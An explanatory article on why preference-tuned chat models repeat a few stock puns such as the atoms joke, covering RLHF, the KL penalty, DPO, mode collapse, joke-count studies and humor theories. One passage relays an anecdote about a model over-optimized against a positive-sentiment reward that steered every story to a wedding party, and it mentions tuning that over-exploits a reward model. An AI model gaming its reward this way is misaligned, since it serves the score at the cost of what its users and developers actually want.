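# Why preference-tuned language models tell the same few safe jokes

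## How preference tuning changes what a model says

When asked for a joke, chat assistants built on large language models tend to tell one of a few well-known puns. The standard example is "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything." Jentzsch and Kersting's *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) found that ChatGPT told this pun in early 2023, and that 25 jokes made up about 90 percent of its answers to joke requests. A 2025 forum post, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, reported the same pun from OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Holtzman and West got it from Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 of 15 prompts, although each prompt contained a different secret word.

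Researchers often trace this repetition to preference tuning, the stage of training in which a developer adjusts a model using judgments of which of two answers is better. This explanation depends on how a model produces an answer and how each stage of training changes that process.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats language models this way. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same request can therefore produce different answers,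 and they vary more when the model spreads its probability more widely.

A setting called temperature changes how widely probability is spread across tokens when the software samples one. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, these stay the same at temperature 1. They become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19 percent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100 percent.

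When a model tells a stock joke (a widely known joke in its usual wording), the first few tokens mostly determine the rest. After "Why don't scientists trust", few continuations other than the usual one are likely. If each of fifteen remaining tokens has a probability of 99 percent, the model completes the joke word for word about 86 percent of the time.

### From base model to reward model

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, much of it from the web. It can continue "Tell me a joke" with a joke, but also with a second request or a complaint about jokes, because all of these occur in the text it learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later work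 still builds on these steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to many of the roughly 13,000 training prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller and more uniform body of text.

The second step produces a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had the model write several answers and showed a contractor between four and nine of them to rank. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. To turn comparisons into scores they needed an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

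P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the rewards are equal, P is 50 percent. If A's reward is one point higher, P is 73 percent, and if it is two points higher, P is 88 percent. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

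The reward model imperfectly predicts the choices of raters who don't always agree with one another. The contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 72 percent accurate at predicting the preferences of the raters they were trained on, and 70 percent accurate for raters held out of training. The reward model also gives each response a single score, which combines different reasons for liking it. If a rater prefers one joke because it is funnier and another because it is less likely to offend, the training data records only the choices.

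### The KL penalty and the tuned distribution

In the third step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

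Maximizing reward and nothing else would have a drastic result. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the single best-scoring answer, so any probability on another answer counts as waste. Korbak and colleagues stress that this does not depend on a faulty reward model. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, the ideal solution would be one text, repeated forever. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the distribution the model started with:

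average reward − β × KL(tuned, starting)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The weight β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the model from over-exploiting the reward model, whose scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is also meant to preserve variety and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers.

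This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible tuned model gives each answer y the probability

p_tuned(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here p_start(y) is the probability of the answer before preference tuning, r(y) is its reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. Z is the sum of p_start × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. To prove the result, we solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which then becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between the model in training and the distribution given by the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches the formula's distribution.

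Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, and it drops out when one compares two jokes:

p_tuned(A) / p_tuned(B) = [p_start(A) / p_start(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If jokes A and B earn equal rewards, tuning does not change their relative frequency. If they began equally likely and A's reward is one point higher, A becomes about 2.7 times as likely as B when β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. A joke with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterward.

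As Rafailov and colleagues note, p_start normally comes from the model after SFT, although people often call it the base probability and theoretical treatments sometimes use the base model instead. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the SFT model, so if SFT has already narrowed the range of jokes, the penalty won't widen it again. The formula describes the target of training, which a real run only approximates.

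Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the solution can be turned around. If we know how much tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability, we can recover its reward:

r(y) = β × log(p_tuned(y) / p_start(y)) + β × log Z

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the last term, which would require a sum over every possible answer, cancels. The resulting formula for the raters' choices contains only the language model's probabilities before and after tuning. DPO fits those probabilities directly to a stored set of comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't require training a reward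 model or generating new answers during tuning. The objective is still the same as in RLHF, including β.

Both methods remain in use, alongside newer ones. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Song also reports that developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges, which are language models asked to score or compare answers. Training called RLHF therefore now often uses feedback from models rather than people.

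### Where the term "mode collapse" came from

Mode collapse is when a model gives mostly the same few answers even though many others would be acceptable. The phrase comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network sometimes ends up producing only a few kinds of picture. In November 2022, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, applied the phrase to language models in a widely read post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

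Janus compared OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci. Asked "are bugs real?", the instruction-following model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer to the question, and it gave many individual tokens a probability above 99 percent. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature did not restore variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they stayed close to the template until they soon broke down into nonsense. Janus also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, which led every story it was given to a wedding party.

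The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". Later that month Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explaining that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter on the correction quoted OpenAI's description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human preferences still shaped the model, since raters chose which outputs it would imitate, but it was not trained directly with a reward model or reinforcement learning. Another commenter relayed an OpenAI researcher's remark that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the collapse by imitating them, but nobody in the discussion could check this.

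*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 follow-up from Conjecture, tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, the first OpenAI model in that series with full RLHF. The strong preference for 97 was gone, and across several number prompts the base model did not reliably show the widest spread. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had generated a lot of poetry with these models, was unconvinced because he had found that text-davinci-003 kept returning to one kind of verse far more than its predecessor did. He suspected the measurement was at fault, since next-token probabilities can be widely spread even when the complete answers all turn out alike, as with the wedding parties.

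Researchers now use the name for models tuned by any method. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive stories, dates the first observations of the effect in language models to the introduction of SFT and RLHF, without separating the two.

### The common explanation of the repeated jokes

Commenters on the forum post about the atoms joke guessed at the cause. One suggested that newer models had picked the joke up from published conversations with older ones. Another thought that developers had independently converged on whatever the least demanding rater finds funny, which is close to the usual account. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of that account as it concerns repetition, with jokes among its main examples. People often add a claim about safety training, and the recipe for InstructGPT shows why. OpenAI selected its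 raters partly for their skill at spotting harmful text and instructed them to take biased or toxic language into account. The combined explanation has four premises.

1. **Raters favor familiar text.** When two answers are equally good, people tend to prefer the more predictable one, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.
2. **Reward models learn this.** A reward model fitted to such choices gives a familiar joke a higher score than an equally good unfamiliar one.
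3. **Optimization amplifies it.** Training against those scores turns a small advantage in reward into a large advantage in probability, until a few jokes crowd out the rest.
4. **Safety training removes risky material.** Developers penalize answers that might offend or do harm, and the jokes that depend on such material disappear with them.

Raters, reward models and optimization may explain why models repeat the same jokes, and safety training may explain why those jokes are harmless. Either explanation could be true without the other.

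## How often models repeat the same jokes

The first count of a chatbot's jokes still seems to be the largest. Jentzsch and Kersting made it in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, because they had noticed ChatGPT repeating jokes word for word. The jokes were also strikingly well made for a program that still made mistakes elsewhere. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that ChatGPT was repeating jokes from its training data, or even taking them from a list OpenAI had built into it.

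### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting sent ChatGPT about a thousand requests for a joke, using ten wordings such as "I would love to hear a joke." They made each request in a new chat so that earlier jokes couldn't influence the answer. OpenAI did not yet offer an official API, so the researchers used the public website, at no more than 74 requests an hour and with OpenAI's sampling settings. They collected 1,008 jokes because asking whether ChatGPT knew any good jokes sometimes produced several at once. The wording made no other noticeable difference.

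The hard part of such a count is deciding when two answers are the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts. Many of these differed only in line breaks or in an opening phrase such as "How about this one", and stripping those out left 128. Jentzsch and Kersting then grouped different wordings of the same pun. One version asks why the bicycle fell over and another why it couldn't stand up by itself, but in both the answer is that it was two-tired, so they counted as one joke. After this step, 25 jokes accounted for about 90 percent of the answers. These were the five most common:

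| Times told | Joke |
|---|---|
| 140 | Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field. |
| 122 | Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing. |
| 121 | Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems. |
| 119 | Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything. |
| 79 | Why did the cookie go to the doctor? Because it was feeling crumbly. |

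The first four jokes make up 502 of the 1,008 answers, almost exactly half. The paper gives the total for all 25 jokes as 917 in one place and 909 in another, and the counts in its appendix add up to 920. All three totals are between 90 and 91.3 percent of the answers, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

The counts are too uneven for ChatGPT to have been picking at random from 25 stored jokes. In that case each would have come up about 40 times, but the scarecrow joke came up 140 times and the two rarest of the 25 came up 5 times each. A language model that gives some jokes a much higher probability than others would produce this kind of pattern. The jokes were also old, and Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25, word for word, through an ordinary web search.

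The jokes were also very similar. All but one of the 1,008 responses were a question followed by its answer, and nearly all depended on a word or phrase with two meanings. Many featured an object or an animal in a human situation, such as a banana at the doctor's or a cup of coffee filing a police report.

Of the 99 answers that did not match a top joke, about half were altered versions of one. Some still worked, but others lost the pun. In one stock joke a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another he puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT twice combined these into a joke about a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly. It correctly told the stock joke about money in a blender, in which the man wants liquid assets, six times. It also turned the sad math book into a physics book that was sad because it had many formulas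 to memorize and few friends to share them with.

When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes on particular subjects, it fitted each subject into the same question-and-answer form. For a joke about cats, it asked why a cat put its paw in the air and answered that it was to catch a snowflake, which has the form of a joke but isn't one. Its joke about a physics student who broke up with a lab partner because there was "no chemistry" worked better, though it resembles an existing joke about two teachers.

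Jentzsch and Kersting also tested whether ChatGPT could recognize how its jokes worked. It correctly explained 23 of the 25, but it also explained jokes that made no sense, including one of its own about a cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". The researchers then rewrote the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each original and rewrite was. It identified all the originals as jokes, but only about half of the versions that kept the pun and combined the question and answer into one statement. It also labeled about half as jokes when the rewrite kept the question form and silly subject but removed the pun. The familiar form therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the wordplay.

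The study covers one version of one model and cannot show where the repetition came from. Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that ChatGPT had memorized its most frequent jokes during training, perhaps in the RLHF step, but they could not test this without access to the model or its training data. Collecting jokes from the base model as well would help separate the effect of tuning from the popularity of the jokes. These puns are all over the web, so the base model might also repeat them often.

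### The effective number of jokes

"25 jokes" makes ChatGPT sound more varied than it was, since some of the 25 hardly ever came up. A better summary is the effective number of jokes, which is how many equally common jokes would produce the same amount of repetition:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

Here p₁ is the share of answers that are the first joke, p₂ the share that are the second, and so on. The chance that two answers picked at random are both the first joke is p₁ × p₁, so the sum in the brackets is the chance that they are the same joke. Two jokes told equally often have an effective number of 2. If one of them makes up 90 percent of the answers, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the effective number falls to 1.2.

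For ChatGPT, the squares of the 25 counts in the appendix (140² + 122² + 121² and so on) add up to 78,068. Dividing by 1,008² gives 0.077, so two random answers were the same joke about 1 time in 13, and the effective number of jokes was about 13. The 88 answers missing from the appendix barely change the result, because a joke told only a few times adds almost nothing to the sum. At these rates, a person who asked for a joke in five separate chats would hear a repeat about 55 percent of the time.

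Some researchers use a different formula, the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which gives rare answers more weight. For the same counts, it gives an effective number of about 15 if we ignore the 88 unlisted answers, and about 23 if we assume each was a different joke. Effective numbers from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula and treated rare answers the same way.

### Counts on newer models

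Nobody appears to have published an equally systematic count for the models of 2025 or 2026, and researchers still rely on the 2023 figure for ChatGPT. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites that figure as its evidence of repetition, although the joke-writing system it describes uses GPT-5 and two Claude models.

The newer evidence comes from small samples. In one, Holtzman and West sent 15 prompts to Claude Opus 4.6, and 11 produced the atoms joke. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, and the 11 atoms jokes form 55 matching pairs, so at least half of all pairs matched, compared with 1 in 13 for ChatGPT in 2023. This suggests that the newer model was much more repetitive, but the two studies asked for jokes in different ways. Every prompt to Claude also contained a secret word, and nobody knows how that affects the choice of joke.

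*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model after ordinary SFT. Four were about a chicken that went to a séance and three were the atoms joke, so 9 of the 45 pairs of answers matched, or 1 in 5. Three of the model's five jokes also appear, in nearly the same form, on ChatGPT's list from 2023. The paper uses the ten answers to illustrate a contrast between two training methods, so they may not be typical. They show that a model can repeat the same stock jokes after learning to imitate example answers, without a reward model. But as with text-davinci-002, those examples could have come from preference-tuned models.

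The number of different jokes in the same ten answers depends on how they are grouped. An exact comparison of the text gives seven, because the séance joke appears with and without "Q:" and "A:" and with different punctuation. Grouping the answers by pun gives five. The count falls to four if the séance joke and a joke about a chicken crossing a playground are both treated as versions of the chicken crossing the road.

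A comparison of whole texts may miss a repeated joke, especially in longer answers. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* includes sample answers in which chatbots tell the scarecrow joke or the atoms joke and then add a line of their own, such as a remark about a computer taking a "byte-sized vacation". In that study, a neural network identified with 97.1 percent accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Two chatbots can therefore have recognizably different styles and still tell the same joke.

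*NoveltyBench* (2025) tests how varied a model's answers are. It draws several answers to a request such as "Tell me a riddle", uses a classifier to sort them into groups, and counts the groups. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the test, NoveltyBench's developers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by whether a person who had seen one would gain anything from seeing the other. They trained the classifier on 1,000 of these judgments.

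Counting groups of matching jokes, which is close to what Jentzsch and Kersting did by hand, ignores how often each joke occurs. Suppose one model tells five jokes twice each, and another tells one joke six times and four others once. Both score 5 distinct jokes out of 10. But 1 pair of answers in 9 matches for the first model and 1 in 3 for the second, so a user of the second would notice the repetition much sooner.

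### Why different models tell the atoms joke

*What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, the 2025 forum post, followed up the atoms joke by asking o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for five more jokes each. The only match among those fifteen was a joke from Claude and Gemini that skeletons don't fight each other because they don't have the guts. The models evidently had many jokes available but told the same one first. Asking for more jokes is also a different task from asking for the first, since the model has its earlier jokes in context and a good answer avoids repeating them.

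The author found similar agreement outside jokes. Asked for their "#1 fact about the ocean", all three models chose a fact about the oxygen it produces, though Claude and Gemini had each listed other facts in their reasoning. The answers varied more when the author asked for a dish to cook. The agreement is striking, but each model answered only once, so it could be a coincidence. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) provides some larger-scale evidence of agreement about humor. When five models chose the funniest card in a party game, they agreed with one another more than with people.

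Commenters in the discussion made the two guesses mentioned earlier, that newer models copied the joke from published chatbot conversations and that different developers' raters have the same undemanding taste. The commenter who pointed to the raters added that developers now train on one another's material. They use a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one (distillation), use the same LLM judges, and share datasets. As evidence, the commenter cited models from other companies that sometimes describe themselves as trained by OpenAI.

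Nobody in the discussion tested any of these explanations. In the 2023 count, ChatGPT was already telling the atoms joke in about 12 percent of its answers within two months of its release, when the web held few published conversations with it. Copying might have spread the habit to later models, but something else must have started it. ChatGPT also told the scarecrow, tomato and math-book jokes slightly more often than the atoms joke. If later models had simply copied the jokes ChatGPT told most often in that period, we would expect them to tell the scarecrow joke at least as often as the atoms joke. However, later versions of ChatGPT may have told different jokes most often, and nobody has published the counts that would show this.

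One could test these explanations by taking a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release and tuning it on answers and judgments written by people. If it also settled on the atoms joke, copying from other chatbots would not be necessary to explain the repetition, while a different joke would make shared training material look more important.

### Artificial Hivemind and its critics

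The best-known study of agreement between models, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), covers open-ended requests in general, meaning requests with many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 of these from real conversations with chatbots. For 100 of them, they drew 50 answers from each of 25 models at temperature 1. They compared the answers with embeddings because there were far too many to group by hand.

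An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists u and v is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows in space. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

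When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same nine-word motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared training data and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, and left the question to future research.

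Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Answers to two randomly chosen requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are about different subjects, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs are not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief who steals hours. If such pairs also score above 0.8, a high score does not show that two models had the same idea.

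Many pairs of answers with different main ideas still score above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. When a language model labeled the main idea of each answer, 20 percent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. When a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, 32 percent did. The typical different-idea pair scored 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from the answers sharing a subject, a length and a chatbot's manner.

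Some of the convergence remains, however. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 percent of answer pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs under the clustering method and 3.1 times the rate under the labeling method. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this convergence is real but argue that the original comparison exaggerated it.

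Embedding similarity is especially likely to mismeasure repetition in jokes. The scarecrow joke and the tomato joke are different, but both open with a short question beginning "Why did the" and end in a pun, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. Embedding similarity would therefore tend to overstate the repetition in a set of different puns. It might also understate repetition when a chatbot surrounds the same pun with new remarks.

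Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, using the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, whereas the answers in that paper had seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6 percent. In answers from 43 other models, which they obtained from Jiang and colleagues, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 percent.

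Using their own method, the critics found very strong repetition in this example. But time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so models are probably less repetitive in general than this example suggests.

Their effective number of metaphors also depends heavily on the counting rule. The entropy formula gave 6.2, but most of that variety came from 132 of the 750 answers, which each offered several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. The same problem arises in counting jokes when a chatbot replies with a list. Anyone who wants to know what a user hears after asking for one joke should count only the first joke in each list or leave those replies out.

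### How varied people are

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but did not use the paid participants' answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided this problem by using answers that American students had given around 2004. Parikh sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 language models, eight times each. One-word answers can be compared without embeddings or an LLM judge, because two answers either match or they don't. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the students' first answers.

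The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the students'. For trees, "oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers and 31 percent of the students'. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

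Pooling the answers could distort this comparison, since each student answered once and each model eight times. For the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh therefore also counted only each model's most frequent answer. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. About 92 percent of these model answers matched one from at least one student, so the models mostly gave answers that people also give, but with much less variety. The procedures differed, since the students were listing as many examples as they could. The students were also similar in age and background, so a broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers.

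In the census, the models' favorite answer was usually not the most common word, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that models give whatever answer is most common in their training text. When Parikh asked the models to "pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity", which ranked 113th in general word frequency among the 122 words they gave. The favorite was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories. It took 63 percent of replies on average, but would have taken 12 percent if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency. So we can't assume that models favor the atoms joke because it is the most common joke on the web, and nobody seems to have counted whether it is.

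Newer models don't generally give more varied answers either. With successive releases, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave answers closer to the common ones, while some of the Claude models from generation 5 moved away from them. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. This fits the forum author's observation that two models considered several facts about the ocean before choosing the same one.

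The favorite answer also depends on the language. Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked models for a word in 44 languages, and "serendipity" was the most common answer only in English. The favorite was "sun" in Russian and Spanish, "peace" in Hebrew and Arabic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. The joke counts so far are all for English. The atoms joke depends on an English double meaning, so models probably have other favorite jokes in other languages.

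Models in the census also tended to agree on a second choice. When a model named an inventor other than Edison, it named Tesla 95 percent of the time. The forum author's follow-up jokes overlapped much less, but fifteen jokes are too few to settle whether models also share a second most common joke.

When comparing models, it helps to know how often each one repeats its own answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* measured overlap within and between models using lists of 100 historical events. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events on average, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14, so asking a different company's model added only a little variety. The same comparison would be easy to make with jokes, by collecting several hundred first jokes from each of several models, grouping them by pun, and comparing how often two jokes match within a model and between models.

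Comparing ChatGPT with people is harder for jokes than for trees, because there are two reasonable comparisons. One is with a single person who has to tell a joke to 1,008 strangers. That person might tell the same favorite every time, for an effective number of 1, and ChatGPT was more varied than that. The other is with 1,008 people who each tell one joke. This comparison suits the question of what the public hears, since a single chatbot now answers requests that would once have gone to many different people. No study has collected jokes from such a crowd and counted them by Jentzsch and Kersting's rules. Researchers who do so now would have to watch people answer, or use jokes collected before late 2022, to be sure that the jokes did not come from a chatbot.

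## What makes a joke funny, and three meanings of a safe joke

A model that tells everyone the atoms joke is repetitive, but the joke may still be good. How much enjoyment listeners lose to the repetition depends partly on whether a joke has to surprise them to be funny. Most theories of humor start from incongruity, a clash between what the setup leads the listener to expect and what the punchline delivers. They disagree about what else a joke needs.

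### Incongruity and its resolution

Kant and Schopenhauer both traced laughter to broken expectations. In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls turned this idea into a model of how people understand jokes. *The Cognitive Psychology of Humour in Written Puns* (Boylan, 2018) describes the process as a kind of problem solving. In this model, the setup leads the listener to predict what comes next. The punchline breaks the prediction, and the listener looks for a reading of the joke in which the punchline makes sense. The listener is amused if they find one and only puzzled if they don't.

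Suls expected jokes of moderate difficulty to be the funniest. Studies of schoolchildren in the 1960s had found something similar. Up to the fourth grade, children enjoyed a set of cartoons more as they understood them better, but fifth graders, who understood the cartoons best, enjoyed them less.

In the atoms joke, the question leads the listener to expect a scientific reason for distrusting atoms. The answer, that they make up everything, first sounds like an accusation of lying, which makes no sense for atoms. Then the listener notices that "make up" also means "constitute". That meaning fits atoms but gives no reason to distrust them, so the resolution is incomplete. This may not matter much. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* compared 1,759 puns that told some kind of story and found no significant difference in funniness between those with complete and incomplete resolutions.

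The main objection to Suls's model is that many incongruities are not funny even after someone resolves them. A cryptic crossword clue misleads the solver and then turns out to make sense, but solving it is usually satisfying rather than funny. Some jokes are also funny with hardly any resolution. In one that Boylan discusses, an elephant sits on a marshmallow to avoid falling into the hot chocolate, and this explanation is stranger than what it explains. Suls replied in 1983 that a resolution need not be complete, and that listeners can suspend disbelief for a nonsense joke. This lets the model account for such jokes but makes it harder to test, since almost any punchline partly explains its setup.

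### Opposed scripts

The linguist Victor Raskin proposed two conditions for a text to be a joke. It must be compatible with two scripts, and the scripts must be opposites. A script here is the knowledge that a word or situation brings to mind, such as what normally happens on a visit to the doctor. In a thesis on the language of humor, Chambers attributes the theory's influence to the claim that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

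The atoms joke meets both conditions. The phrase "make up" fits one script about a liar and another about what matter consists of. The scripts are opposites because a liar invents things that aren't real, while atoms form everything that is.

In 1991 Raskin and Salvatore Attardo extended this into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes a joke by six features: the opposed scripts, the logical mechanism that connects them, the situation, the target (whoever the joke makes fun of), the narrative strategy and the exact language. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used most of these features to have language models write captions for New Yorker cartoons. In one cartoon, office workers sit in a meeting with gigantic coffee cups. The scripts are an ordinary meeting and an absurd amount of coffee, and in the human-written caption someone asks a colleague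 to pass a cow. Their system outperformed other captioning methods by about 7 percent on average, so the theory seems useful for writing jokes.

It also points to the lack of a target in most of ChatGPT's favorite jokes from 2023, a similarity beyond their question-and-answer form and double meanings. The atoms joke, for example, mentions scientists but doesn't mock them.

Aharoni objects that "script opposition" is just a new name for incongruity. The word "opposite" is so flexible that, with some effort, one can find an opposition between almost any two scripts. This makes it hard to name a text with two meanings that the theory excludes.

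### Benign violations

In 2010, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed a different extra ingredient. They argued that people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, acceptable. One of their examples was a church that raffled off a large SUV to attract members. Churchgoers were less likely to find this funny than people who did not go to church, presumably because they cared more about how a church should behave. The theory explains why the same joke can amuse one audience and upset another, which incongruity alone does not.

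Puns are the difficult case for the theory because most of them seem to violate nothing. A defender can reply that a pun breaks a rule of language by using a word in two senses at once. But if that counts as a violation, so can any departure from what is normal, and the theory comes close to the incongruity theory it was meant to improve on. In *The Frog Test*, Amir (2016) makes the related complaint that many of the conditions in humor theories are too vague to check against a collection of jokes.

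The atoms joke fits the theory better than many puns do. Lying is wrong, but atoms can't lie, so the accusation is harmless. The violation is very weak. If stronger violations made better jokes, inoffensive jokes should generally be less funny, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that they are. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, 25 people rated hostile jokes 2.74 on average and non-hostile jokes 2.81, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the difference was not significant. Boylan found that mildly aggressive puns were funnier than gentle ones when people didn't already know them, but aggression made no difference for familiar puns. Boylan left out sexist, racist and very aggressive puns, so this result may not extend to them.

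### Measuring surprise with a language model

Researchers can use a language model's probabilities to measure how unexpected a punchline is. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, did this with GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. They gave it a setup followed by a punchline of n tokens and recorded the probabilities it assigned at each position. From these they calculated two averages:

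uncertainty = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_w pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

surprisal = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here pᵢ(w) is the probability of token w at position i of the punchline, and yᵢ is the token that appears there. Uncertainty is the average entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many continuations. Surprisal is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1 percent has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with a probability of 99 percent has a surprisal of 0.01.

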